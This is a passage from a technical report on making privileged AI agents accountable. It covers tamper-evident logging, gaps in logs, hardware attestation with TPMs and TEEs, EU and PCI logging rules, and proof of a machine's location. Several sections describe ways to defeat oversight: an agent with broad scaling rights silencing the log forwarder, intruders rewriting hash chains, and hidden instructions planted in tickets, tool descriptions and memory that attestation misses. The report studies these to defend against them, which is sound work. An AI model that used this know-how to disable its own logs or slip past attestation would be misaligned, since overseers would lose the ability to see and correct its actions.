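This works because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Suppose a forger produced a different log of the same length with the same final hash `h(n)`. The auditor could compare the two logs step by step, starting at the end. Whenever the inputs to a step are the same, the entries and the previous hashes match, and the auditor moves back one step. Since the logs differ somewhere, the auditor must eventually reach a step where different inputs gave the same hash. Forging such a log is therefore at least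 as hard as finding two inputs with the same hash.

Every program that hashes a log entry must turn it into bytes in exactly the same way. Otherwise, two programs that write the same fields in different orders would get different hashes for the same entry. Oswal and Cadeddu's system therefore converts each entry to a standard form before hashing it.

The formula's main weakness is that it contains no secret, so an intruder with full access to the log can change an entry and recompute every later hash. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short entries in seconds. The forged chain is internally consistent, so an auditor can detect the change only by comparing the chain with a hash saved earlier where the intruder couldn't alter it. Companies can regularly deposit the latest hash elsewhere, such as with an auditor or in a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes depositing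 such evidence on a blockchain for agents on long tasks. If the company deposits a hash every ten minutes, an intruder can still rewrite up to ten minutes of entries unnoticed.

Signatures reduce the number of people who can forge the chain. Oswal and Cadeddu's system signs each entry with a key that never leaves a key-management service, so an intruder who obtains only the database can't produce valid signatures. But they acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who had already exported a copy would have evidence of the change. They therefore want customers to export the records and check them with an independent tool, without using the vendor's systems.

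*Agent Flight Recorder* cites an older technique, which Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called forward integrity in 1997, for protecting entries written before a break-in. In a simple version, the machine and an auditor start with the same secret key. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to compute a tag, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 5,000 finds only the current key and can't work backwards to the earlier ones. The auditor can compute all the keys from the first one and check every tag. The intruder can still write false entries from that point on. The intruder can also delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter log that is still valid, so the auditor needs to know independently how many entries there should be.

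Hash chains are slow to use for checking a single entry. To prove that an entry halfway through a million-entry chain belongs to it, the company must produce the 500,000 entries that follow. At one kilobyte each, those entries total half a gigabyte, much of it about unrelated tasks.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. With eight entries, the log first computes eight hashes, `L1` to `L8`. It then joins neighbours and hashes them, which gives four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company provides the entry and three hashes:

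1. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get `L3` and combines it with the supplied `L4`. The result covers entries 3 and 4.
2. The auditor combines this with the supplied hash for entries 1 and 2. The result covers entries 1 to 4.
3. The auditor combines this with the supplied hash for entries 5 to 8 and compares the result with the root obtained earlier.

Each step doubles the number of entries covered, so the proof needs about log₂(n) hashes for a log of n entries. A log of 1,000,000 entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so an auditor who keeps only yesterday's root can detect changes to those entries.

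The supplied hashes don't directly reveal the other entries, but an auditor could guess a short, predictable entry and check the guess by hashing it. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

### Events that nobody wrote down

Neither structure can show that the log is complete. The final hash and the root depend only on the entries that the log received. If the infrastructure agent deletes a database and no system writes an entry, the log has the same hashes as if the deletion had never happened, so an auditor who has only the log can't detect the deletion, however strong the hash function is.

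Log entries can go missing for ordinary reasons, and the remaining entries will still pass verification. In Kubernetes, an administrator writes a policy that sets how much detail the API server records for each kind of request, and the lowest level records nothing. The API server can also buffer entries and send them in batches. If requests arrive too quickly, the buffer overflows and drops entries.

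Agents make log overflow more likely. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a person whose request fails reads the error and stops, whereas an agent may keep retrying. Their system therefore keeps one row for each type of undefined action and updates that row on every attempt instead of adding a new one. This stops a looping agent from filling the table, but a single row does little to help an investigator reconstruct the order of events. To limit the log's size and still help investigators, a company could record the first and last attempts in full and count those in between.

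A partial extract from a log can mislead in the same way. Oswal and Cadeddu stress that a set of records can be incomplete even if each record verifies individually. An export should therefore state what period it covers and whether it is complete, with "no" as the default if the software can't determine completeness. They admit that an earlier version of their system got this wrong.

One way to reduce gaps in the log is to write an entry before each action and another after it. If the first write fails, the system refuses the action. Kubernetes offers a strict mode that works roughly like this: a request fails if the API server can't log its arrival. But in this mode, a broken log stops all changes to the cluster, including the ones needed to repair it. Many companies would probably rather accept a gap in the log than block changes to the checkout service during a sale. They might still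 choose the strict mode for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as creating a privileged account.

Comparing independent logs can also expose gaps. Suppose that in one day the harness logs 1,030 requests to the cluster under the infrastructure agent's identity, while the API server logs 1,034. The four extra requests may come from a script that the agent started, a failure in the harness log, or someone else using the agent's credential. The counts don't show which, but the investigator can examine the four extra entries. If the harness log has more entries than the API server's, some requests never arrived or the cluster failed to log them. The comparison can't detect an action that both logs missed.

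### Keeping the log beyond the agent's reach

An agent with privileged credentials may be able to change the systems that monitor it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an attacker who compromises an agent could erase the evidence unless the log is protected. It recommends append-only storage, hash chains, and deposits in an outside log.

An agent can also cut off new log entries without editing old ones. The infrastructure agent's role allows it to change how many copies of a service are running. If the administrator grants this for every service in the cluster, including the one that forwards the logs, the agent can set the forwarder's number of copies to zero. The hash chain of existing entries still verifies, but no new entries leave the cluster. An administrator who wrote the role to prevent tampering might easily miss this, because nothing in the role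 mentions logs.

The company should examine every credential that the agent can obtain, including those it could create for itself. None should allow the agent to delete log entries, change what gets logged, stop the program that forwards entries, or use the key that signs them. Companies commonly send entries to a separate cloud account with its own administrators. The sending machines may add entries there but not read, overwrite or delete any. Some storage services can also block all deletions for a fixed period, even by an administrator.

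Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a check inside the agent's own process fails when the process fails, and the same is true of a harness log kept there. If the harness and the agent's commands share the Dublin machine, a command may be able to edit the log before anyone copies it. Running the harness on a different machine from the commands, as Anthropic's hosted service can, puts the log out of their reach. Otherwise, the harness should send each entry to another machine immediately, so that an intruder has seconds rather than hours to alter it.

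Rajagopalan and Rao keep the log, the register of agents and the access rules in a separate control plane, protected by hash chains and other cryptographic checks. They claim that every operation leaves an audit trail that nobody can later repudiate, but this depends on their explicit assumption that attackers don't compromise the control plane. The company therefore still has to guard the control plane, although it can guard this smaller system more closely.

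Security teams may also want agents that read the logs. One use that Booth and colleagues suggest NIST might study is agents that analyse security information and then recommend or take action. Such an agent should have read-only access. The log storage then becomes a target application itself, so the record of who read what has to be kept somewhere else.

### The cost of full transcripts

Full transcripts are much larger than the log entry shown above. Suppose a task takes 12 calls to the model. The first sends 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and each later call repeats the whole conversation and adds 5,000 more. Storing every request in full means storing 450,000 tokens, or about 1.8 megabytes at four bytes per token. At 10,000 tasks a day, that is about 3.3 terabytes in six months. Storing only the new text from each call reduces the total to about 0.5 terabytes, and one-kilobyte log entries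 for the same calls take up 22 gigabytes.

Most companies that run agents on this scale can afford a few terabytes of plain storage. Tools that make logs searchable often charge by volume, so it makes sense to index only the short entries and keep the transcripts in cheaper storage.

Confidentiality is the more serious problem. A transcript contains everything the agent read, which may include customer records, source code and passwords printed by commands. The log then becomes a second copy of the company's most sensitive data, often open to different staff. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends removing sensitive fields from logged inputs. Oswal and Cadeddu are stricter about actions that nobody has classified yet. They store only the parameter names, in a table with no column for values.

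Removing values also removes evidence an investigator may need, such as a customer's support message in which an attacker hid an instruction. A company can keep such text encrypted in separate storage and put only its hash into the chained log. It might require two people to approve each decryption. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the text or its key. The hash chain remains valid because the log entry hasn't changed.

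Transcripts also expose staff, because they show the engineer's questions, her mistakes and when she worked, which a manager could use to judge her performance. Most investigations need only the joined entries at first, so investigators can leave the transcript closed until they see an entry that justifies opening it. The company should also decide in advance whether managers may use transcripts for anything other than investigations, and tell the engineer what it decides.

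### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, a category defined largely by a system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use.

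Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute explains that for other systems, the necessary data depend on the system's risk assessment and purpose. Article 12 also doesn't mention tamper evidence, so an editable text file could meet its wording.

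*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is an interpretation of Article 12 rather than a settled rule, but it applies well to an engineer who clicks "allow" without reading the change.

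Two other articles set the retention period. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, covers providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market. Article 26(6), according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. A company that never receives the model host's logs therefore doesn't have to keep them. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

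None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026, citing among other reasons delays in preparing technical standards. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Companies often replace the models in their agents, so coverage of older agents will depend partly on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

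A privileged credential alone doesn't make an agent high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses in Annex III. An agent that rejects job applicants would probably count as high-risk even if it could only read a database. The infrastructure agent probably would not, although it can take down the whole shop. Regulation 2026/1744 also narrows the definition of a safety component by excluding systems used only for purposes such as automation or service efficiency.

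Splitting a task among several agents may not avoid the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) extend high-risk classification to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines could still change after consultation.

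In the United States, NIST has not yet published logging controls specifically for agents. Its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already requires federal systems to log what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved, but leaves the retention period to each organisation. These controls apply to an agent inside a federal system as they do to any other program, but they don't mention model versions or instructions. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the catalogue to AI. Its proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents, but the only available draft, an outline from January 2026, covers predictive AI. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation, but don't prescribe an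 answer.

Because the shop takes card payments, it has a firmer retention requirement under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose by contract. Version 4.0.1 requires businesses to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available for immediate analysis. The standard applies to systems that handle card data or affect the security of that data, so it would cover the checkout cluster's log whether an engineer, a script or an agent made the change. Each entry must identify the user, the type of event, the time, the origin, the affected resource and whether the action succeeded. It need not include the model, its instructions or the task, so the shop could comply and still be unable to explain why its agent set the checkout service to zero.

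## Can an agent's machine and software prove what they are?

The harness supplies the model version and configuration hash in the log entry for the checkout change. An intruder who controls the Dublin machine can make the harness log the approved values while the machine runs something else. Remote attestation makes this harder because part of the reporting comes from hardware, which keeps hashes of the software the machine loads and signs them for a verifier elsewhere.

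### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334, an architecture for remote attestation, divides the work among three roles. The attester produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence against approved values and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to issue a credential. For the infrastructure agent, the attester is the Dublin machine, the verifier is a service that the company's security team runs, and the relying party is the company's login service. One program can fill two roles, as when SPIRE's server checks a machine's evidence and then issues the machine's identity.

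A separate verifier is convenient because the evidence is technical and changes with every software update. The login service only has to handle "approved" or "not approved". The roles also stay the same whatever hardware produces the evidence. A draft on attestation from the IETF, an internet standards body, uses these terms, and its requirements are meant to suit a TPM or protected processors from any of several makers.

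According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, a verifier can also use attestation to decide whether to authorise a tool or accept another agent's results. The survey adds that the evidence is only as useful as the relying party's ability to interpret it. For example, a login service can learn very little from a valid signature over a hash it doesn't recognise.

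### How a TPM records what a machine loaded

A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a chip with a few registers for measurements, which are usually hashes of software. The boot registers go back to a fixed starting value, such as all zeros, when the machine restarts. Software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then computes

```
new value = H( old value ‖ measurement )
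```

This is the same construction as the hash chain for log entries. During start-up, each component measures the next one before running it. Suppose the Dublin machine starts in two steps, first a boot loader and then the operating system's kernel:

```
P0 = 000...0
P1 = H( P0 ‖ H(loader) )
P2 = H( P1 ‖ H(kernel) )
```

Now suppose an intruder replaces the loader and leaves the kernel alone. The register becomes

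```
Q1 = H( P0 ‖ H(altered loader) )     differs from P1
Q2 = H( Q1 ‖ H(kernel) )             differs from P2
```

The kernel's measurement is the same in both cases, but the final value differs because the second step includes the result of the first. The altered loader can't correct this because the TPM adds the loader's hash to the register before the loader runs. The loader can submit any false measurement `X` for the kernel, but to avoid detection it would need an `X` for which `H( Q1 ‖ X )` equals `P2`, and nobody can feasibly find one. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the measurements then start again with the altered loader.

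The component that takes the first measurement runs without being measured first. It is usually a small piece of firmware that the manufacturer tries to make unchangeable. An attacker who can replace it can submit false measurements for everything that follows.

The final value shows that something changed but not which component, so the machine also keeps a list of the individual measurements. A verifier can recompute the register's value from this list, and if the result matches the signed value, the list is the one that produced it. To support this, a device has to store measurements in a protected place, extend them, and authenticate the list to a remote user (Narayanan, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023).

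### One exchange, from random number to credential

The infrastructure agent needs a new credential, so its machine has to show its current state.

1. The verifier generates a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the Dublin machine.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is called a quote.
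3. The machine returns the quote with its list of measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks, through a chain of certificates, that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM.
5. The verifier recomputes the register values from the list and compares the measurements with those the company has approved.
6. If everything matches, the verifier sends a positive result to the login service, which issues a short-lived credential. Otherwise the agent gets nothing.

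The nonce stops an intruder from recording a good quote, altering the machine and sending the old quote later. It doesn't stop a relay, in which a compromised machine forwards the nonce to a clean machine and presents that machine's quote as its own. To prevent this, the evidence must include the hash of a public key whose private key stays on the attested machine. The login service then ties the credential to that key, so the compromised machine can't use the credential.

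Administrators must keep the list of approved values current. A security update to the kernel changes `P2`, so the verifier will reject an updated machine until somebody adds the new value. If the list lags behind, administrators will be tempted to loosen the check. They must also remove old values, because a verifier that still approves last year's kernel will accept machines with the flaws that the update fixed.

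### Protected processors and accelerators

A TPM records which software a machine loads but doesn't keep the machine's memory private. Even if the Dublin machine booted exactly the expected software, its administrator may still be able to read the agent's memory and copy its keys. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent that. The processor encrypts the memory of the protected area, measures what is loaded into it at the start, and signs a report with a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for.

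Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single process. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, so a company can run an ordinary operating system and an unmodified harness inside. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) dates this shift to AMD's SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel's TDX in 2021. It also distinguishes four levels of attestation for such machines. The lowest covers only the processor hardware and its configuration.

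The processor's report mostly covers the system's state at launch. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the system "was launched with the approved software state in a genuine TEE". A full virtual machine then loads drivers and programs that weren't part of that first measurement. Developers therefore often add a virtual TPM, a program that does the TPM chip's job inside a virtual machine and measures components as they load.

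Narayanan and colleagues point out that some cloud providers run the virtual TPM in their own host software, so the customer has to trust the provider, which a TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers built a virtual TPM that runs inside the TEE instead.

The model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator, whose memory the main processor's TEE doesn't cover. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, have a protected mode and produce their own attestation reports. Such a report can show that the GPU is genuine, which firmware it runs and whether the protected mode is available. It doesn't identify the model, so trusted software on the main processor has to do that by hashing the weights before loading them.

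Attestation is most useful when something depends on the result. In an arrangement NVIDIA describes for Kubernetes, a separate service releases the key to an encrypted model only after the machine passes attestation, so an altered machine can't decrypt the model. NVIDIA goes too far in claiming that the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure". The signature is evidence of what software the machine loaded, but whether that software is secure depends on its code.

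### Designs that tie an agent's identity to hardware

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, the most complete design with published measurements. Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine. Its lower layer, the Trusted Agent Platform, isolates the agents from one another and manages storage and the GPU.

A user sends the platform a nonce. The platform creates a new key pair and asks the processor for a signed report that includes the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of the public key. This single signature ties the GPU and the key to the virtual machine. The user checks the reports and agrees on an encryption key with the platform, so an attacker would gain nothing by relaying the messages.

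After each task, Omega hashes the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these hashes with stored ones for the model, the agent's own policy and any fine-tuning add-ons, and returns them with the user's new nonce. The user therefore gets evidence about the task as well as the machine. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation, because only the parts that changed need new measurements.

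| What Omega attests | Time |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output of a task | About 0.2 seconds |

The design stores earlier measurements to save time. If the infrastructure agent repeated all four checks for each of 12 tool calls, attestation would add about five minutes to the task, compared with less than three seconds if it repeated only the last check.

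Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a formal model of a protocol. It confirmed that when a user accepts the report, the result they received was computed by a genuine Omega system in the stated configuration, even if an attacker can read, change and drop all network messages. The proof assumes that processor and GPU attestation works correctly, so it covers the message exchange but not the hardware.

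Omega is designed to use the processor's privilege levels to keep agents away from the platform and the virtual TPM, but Bodea and colleagues evaluated a prototype without this isolation or the measured boot. They estimated that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. This estimate is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the isolation would hold against a hostile agent in this system. Bodea and colleagues also claim in their introduction that Omega matches the performance of unprotected deployments, but in their tests each turn took on average 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, excluding the time for computing measurements.

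Omega runs on AMD processors, but a company with agents at two cloud providers may have to connect machines with processors from different manufacturers. CrossGuard, a 2026 design by Praneeth Kamalaksha Patil, addresses this case. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, CrossGuard records the link between each agent and its TEE on a blockchain, and lets Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP environments attest to each other without shared trust infrastructure. Each side presumably still has to accept the other manufacturer's keys. The blockchain would also preserve any false link recorded on it.

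Otsuka and colleagues report no measurements or attack tests for CrossGuard. They note that the journal that published their paper is unconnected to the former Elsevier journal of the same name. For now, CrossGuard is better treated as a proposal than as evidence that agents can prove their identity across clouds.

A hardware measurement identifies software, so forty identical copies of the infrastructure agent produce forty identical measurements. Otsuka and colleagues similarly warn that someone can replicate a TEE across machines. Telling the copies apart requires each one to have its own key, created inside its own TEE. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol in which two agents attest to each other before they cooperate, ties each session token to one running copy and its execution context, and the token expires when that copy stops. *InterSAGE* calls replay impossible because every nonce is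 valid only once and for a limited time. This holds as long as the receiver keeps a record of the nonces it has accepted.

### What the evidence leaves out

Suppose the infrastructure agent reads a support ticket in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to set the checkout service to zero copies, and the model follows it. A quote taken at that moment still verifies, because the kernel, the harness and the model are all the approved versions. Otsuka and colleagues describe the guarantee of a TEE as "code integrity, not intent integrity", since the protected area executes an agent just as reliably after it has been hijacked.

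Omega's threat model has the same limit. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once the system has validated it, and they don't try to defend against its later compromise.

Ordinary programs have this problem too, since approved code can still contain flaws. It is worse for agents because much of their behaviour depends on text they receive after they start.

| What shapes the agent's behaviour | Does launch evidence cover it? |
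|---|---|
| Kernel and harness program | Yes, with measured boot that extends to the harness |
| Weights of a model on the company's own machine | Only if trusted software hashes them |
| Standing instructions | Only if the harness measures them when it loads them |
| Tool descriptions | Usually not, since an outside server may supply them |
| Memory from earlier tasks | Usually not |
| Documents and tool results read during the task | No |
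| A model behind another company's interface | Only if that company offers evidence |

A tool description is text that tells the model what a tool does and how to call it. If the operator of an outside tool adds "always include the current access token" to the description, the agent may start leaking tokens even though no file on the Dublin machine has changed. *When Agents Handle Secrets* therefore places external tools and interfaces outside the trusted boundary.

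Memory has a similar weakness. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists persistent storage and memory across sessions among the routes for indirect prompt injection. Omega encrypts each agent's stored memory and numbers the entries, so the cloud operator can't alter them or restore an older version undetected. But if the agent reads a malicious ticket and saves a note based on it, Omega protects that note like any other.

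For most companies, the largest gap in attestation is the model. If the infrastructure agent uses a model through another company's API, attesting the Dublin machine can at most establish which harness sent the request. The model name in the response is only the provider's claim. The provider could switch to a smaller or altered version without changing the machine's attestation quote.

Providers could use "confidential inference" to give customers more evidence about the program that handles their prompts. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes TEEs, describes this as keeping the prompt encrypted until it reaches an attested TEE. The customer still needs to know what the program's hash should be and what the program does. If the provider publishes only a hash, customers learn that they all got the same program, which is useful, but they can't inspect it. According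 to policy work mentioned in *2cVM*, independent verification requires open-source firmware and standard attestation protocols.

Otsuka and colleagues also describe SVIP, a method that needs no special hardware and was designed for openly available models. It turns a model's internal states into a signal that identifies which model produced an output. They note that a matching signal doesn't show that the model's reasoning was free of manipulation.

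### Repeated attestation and signed configurations

One response to the limits of launch evidence is to attest more often. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes an architecture that re-attests at the start of each "epoch", which lasts 60 seconds in the paper's medical example. A full attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds, so within an epoch the system only compares the hash of the local policy with the approved hash. If a network failure outlasts the epoch, the agent stops. Each action token also includes the measurement of the TEE, so that a compromised program elsewhere on the host can't reuse the token.

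Repeating the check limits how long an outdated approval stays valid. If the check ran hourly, a machine that restarted into altered software could keep its credential for most of an hour, compared with at most a minute here. But a new quote reveals only changes that have been measured. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the running harness and changes its memory, the registers keep their old values, and the verifier will receive the same acceptable values every 60 seconds.

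Sharma's design hasn't yet run on the hardware it requires. Its target of less than a millisecond for each policy check is an estimate, and the formal check covered a model with only 324 distinct states. The AI model runs on an untrusted GPU, so the TEE protects the policy check but not the computation that produces the agent's choices. Sharma also acknowledges that a harmful action in an allowed format still gets a clean compliance record.

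Signed configurations address the instructions and tool descriptions more directly. The company puts the approved instructions, tool descriptions and model version into one file, and a person with release authority signs it. The harness loads only what matches the signed file. Because the boot process measured the harness, the verifier can confirm that the running harness is the one with the signature check. The harness can also submit the file's hash to the TPM, so the next quote shows which configuration it loaded.

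Measuring the harness in hardware would also partly fix a weakness in Nguyen and Husain's simulation, where the software check relied on the host's own report. It would make the harness somewhat less flexible, because every change to a tool description would need a new signature, and outside tools change without notice. A company could keep its own signed copies of the descriptions and have the harness reject any tool whose description no longer matches its signed copy.

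Signatures can't cover the ticket with the hidden instruction, because reading new tickets is the agent's job. It is better here to attest a program that restricts the agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this idea to guardrails, which are programs that screen an agent's inputs or outputs. The operator can keep the agent private while giving users evidence that a known guardrail ran, though the guardrail may still miss the attack.

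Omega attests its platform and enforces written rules on each tool call. Bodea and colleagues tested the rules against five kinds of attack that planted instructions in the model's input. The rules cut the attacks' success rate from 90–100% to zero, although stopping one kind relied on the user to refuse a suspicious action. The tools were mock-ups and the researchers wrote the rules for these attacks, so the result shows that enforcement works when somebody has anticipated the problem. The share of correct tool calls also fell, from 99% with no planted instructions to 81% with planted instructions and the rules in force.

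The rules blocked the attacks in this test, and the attestation gives a remote user grounds to believe the rules were in force. Neither detects an agent that misuses a permitted action, which is a task for behavioural monitoring.

### Where the hardware guarantee stops

Researchers have published physical attacks on TEEs. *Crossroads* (2026), a design for moving digital assets between blockchains, also cites work on hardware weaknesses that leaked protected data or let attackers forge attestations. Its security therefore doesn't depend on TEEs, which it uses only as an optional extra layer.

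Intel and AMD don't claim that their TEEs protect against physical tampering with the memory hardware. They also don't guarantee that a protected machine stays available, since whoever operates the host can always switch it off. They exclude some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory access patterns, or leave software to prevent them. Omega inherits these gaps, and Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and denial of service from its threat model.

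The Confidential Computing Consortium told NIST that the risk grows with the privileges of the keys an agent holds. A short-lived token is probably enough for an agent that only reads product descriptions. An agent that can create administrator accounts is a more plausible target for someone willing to tamper with a server. The company can withhold that agent's credentials from unattested machines, but it can't inspect the rented server in Dublin for tampering. It has to rely on the provider's guards and access rules, which help only if the server is in the provider's building.

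## Can anyone prove where an agent runs?

Attestation can show which software the Dublin machine loaded, but the quote would still verify if somebody had moved the machine to another country. Proof of residency, which is signed evidence that a machine is within a stated geographic area, needs another source of location data.

### Why the law asks

The main legal reason to verify where an agent runs is data residency, the requirement that certain data stay within a country or region. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, cites two examples. A 2018 circular from the Reserve Bank of India requires payment system operators to store all their payment data, including full transaction details, only in India. South Korea's law on geospatial information prohibits the export of state-led survey data. The EU's General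 Data Protection Regulation allows personal data to leave the EU, but only under certain conditions, such as a finding that the destination protects the data adequately.

An agent can break such a rule without anyone moving a database. Suppose an Indian payment company uses an agent to investigate failed payments. The agent reads transaction records in Mumbai, and the harness includes them in its next request to the model host. If the host is in another country and keeps a transcript, the company's payment data is now stored abroad. If the cloud service routes requests worldwide, the local log entry might not show that the data left India.

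Some rules concern the location of whoever gets access. *Modernizing Workload Security* (Krishnan, 2025), the first version of the same draft, gives the example of a US executive order under which cloud support staff in countries such as China and Iran should not be able to support US customers. A company that gives support work to an agent would have to decide which of the agent's locations counts.

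### What it takes to fake each kind of evidence

The table lists the usual evidence of location, roughly from the easiest to falsify to the hardest.

| Evidence | What a forger needs |
|---|---|
| Place associated with an IP address | A VPN or proxy |
| Cloud region label | Permission to edit the configuration |
| Instance document signed by the cloud provider | A copied document, or the provider's help |
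| TPM key of a machine in a site inventory | A way to move the machine unnoticed, or to alter the inventory |
| Satellite or mobile-network position | False radio signals at the receiver, or false data from the operator |
| Measured signal delay | A relay close to the measuring server, or control of that server |

**IP geolocation** looks up a network address in a database that links ranges of addresses to places. Krishnan points out that network providers can use addresses assigned to one region anywhere in the world, and that a company VPN hides the user's real address. "Impossible travel" alerts, which flag logins from two distant places within a short time, usually depend on the same lookups.

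**A region label** is the name of a cloud region in a configuration or log. In their slides, *IETF 125 — RATS WG Presentation*, Krishnan and colleagues say that these labels provide "zero cryptographic assurance". That is correct, but a label from a large provider is still some evidence, because the provider has contracts to honour and little reason to lie about one customer's server. A label typed in by the company's own staff is weaker evidence because it may be out of date.

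A cloud provider issues a **signed instance document** to identify a rented machine, and the document typically includes the machine's region. A program on the machine can usually read the document and send it elsewhere, so the verifier should also ask for fresh evidence from the machine itself. Even with that evidence, the signature proves only what the provider claimed.

**A TPM key** identifies a machine, and an inventory lists the building where somebody last saw it. This works well for a server in the company's own locked room. For the rented machine in Dublin, the provider keeps the inventory, so the company again relies on the provider.

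**Satellite positioning** comes closer to measuring location directly, but its signals are unauthenticated by default. A forger can replay valid signals with a software-defined radio. Krishnan and colleagues recommend authenticated signals, such as those of Europe's Galileo system, and a second reading from a mobile operator, because the two readings use different channels. They rate a single unauthenticated satellite reading as low trust, so it belongs much higher in the table than its row suggests. Mobile positions can also be wrong if someone sets up a fake base station or pressures the operator.

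The ranking also depends on who might be lying. An outside thief would struggle to move the Dublin server, but the provider could easily move it and still sign the documents. Delay measurements help against a dishonest provider because they rely on a physical limit.

### What a signal delay proves

A landmark is a trusted server at a known place. It sends a fresh random number to the machine, the machine returns an answer computed with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long this took. The signal had to travel to the machine and back, and nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 6 ms, then

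```
distance ≤ speed × round trip / 2
         = 300 km/ms × 6 ms / 2
         = 900 km
```

Light in ordinary glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, which gives a maximum distance of 600 km. Cables take detours and the machine needs time to compute, so the true distance is usually shorter.

Anything that slows the answer makes the machine seem farther away. A machine in Singapore can appear to be in Sydney by waiting before it answers, but it can't appear to be in Dublin. Network congestion also adds delay, so the verifier should repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time. Every measurement gives a valid upper limit on the machine's distance, and the shortest gives the tightest.

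Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an evader could reduce response times with unused ("dark") fibre and fast connections. Their warning is compatible with the 900 km limit, which holds for any connection, but the 600 km figure assumes ordinary fibre. A machine 900 km away on a straight radio link could answer in little more than 6 ms, and a verifier who assumed fibre speed would place it about 600 km away. A verifier who also expected the detours of normal internet routes would place it even closer. The only safe assumption against a determined opponent is therefore that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

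The time a machine takes to compute its answer causes a similar problem. Krishnan reports that TPMs in typical company machines manage only about five signatures per second, or 200 ms each. A 200 ms round trip allows a distance of up to 30,000 km, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the measurement can't rule out any location. Subtracting the usual signing time is risky, because if the verifier subtracts 195 ms and a forger's chip signs in 150 ms, the machine can seem up to 6,750 km nearer than it is. It is safer to subtract nothing and use a faster key that the TPM has certified in advance. An ordinary processor can compute a suitable answer in microseconds, though a key in its memory is easier to steal than one inside a TPM.

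With a landmark in Dublin, a 6 ms round trip rules out Frankfurt, about 1,090 km away, but not Paris (780 km) or London (460 km), so it can't show that the machine is in the EU. The border with Northern Ireland is less than 100 km from Dublin, so ruling out everything beyond it would take a round trip of about half a millisecond. The landmark would have to be very close to the machine, ideally in the same data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise describes the usual precision as "country level", with much better results when the landmark is nearby. Under the same proposal, a machine can legitimately delay its answers so that they only just confirm the permitted region, which keeps its exact site private.

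### Locating a key is not locating a workload

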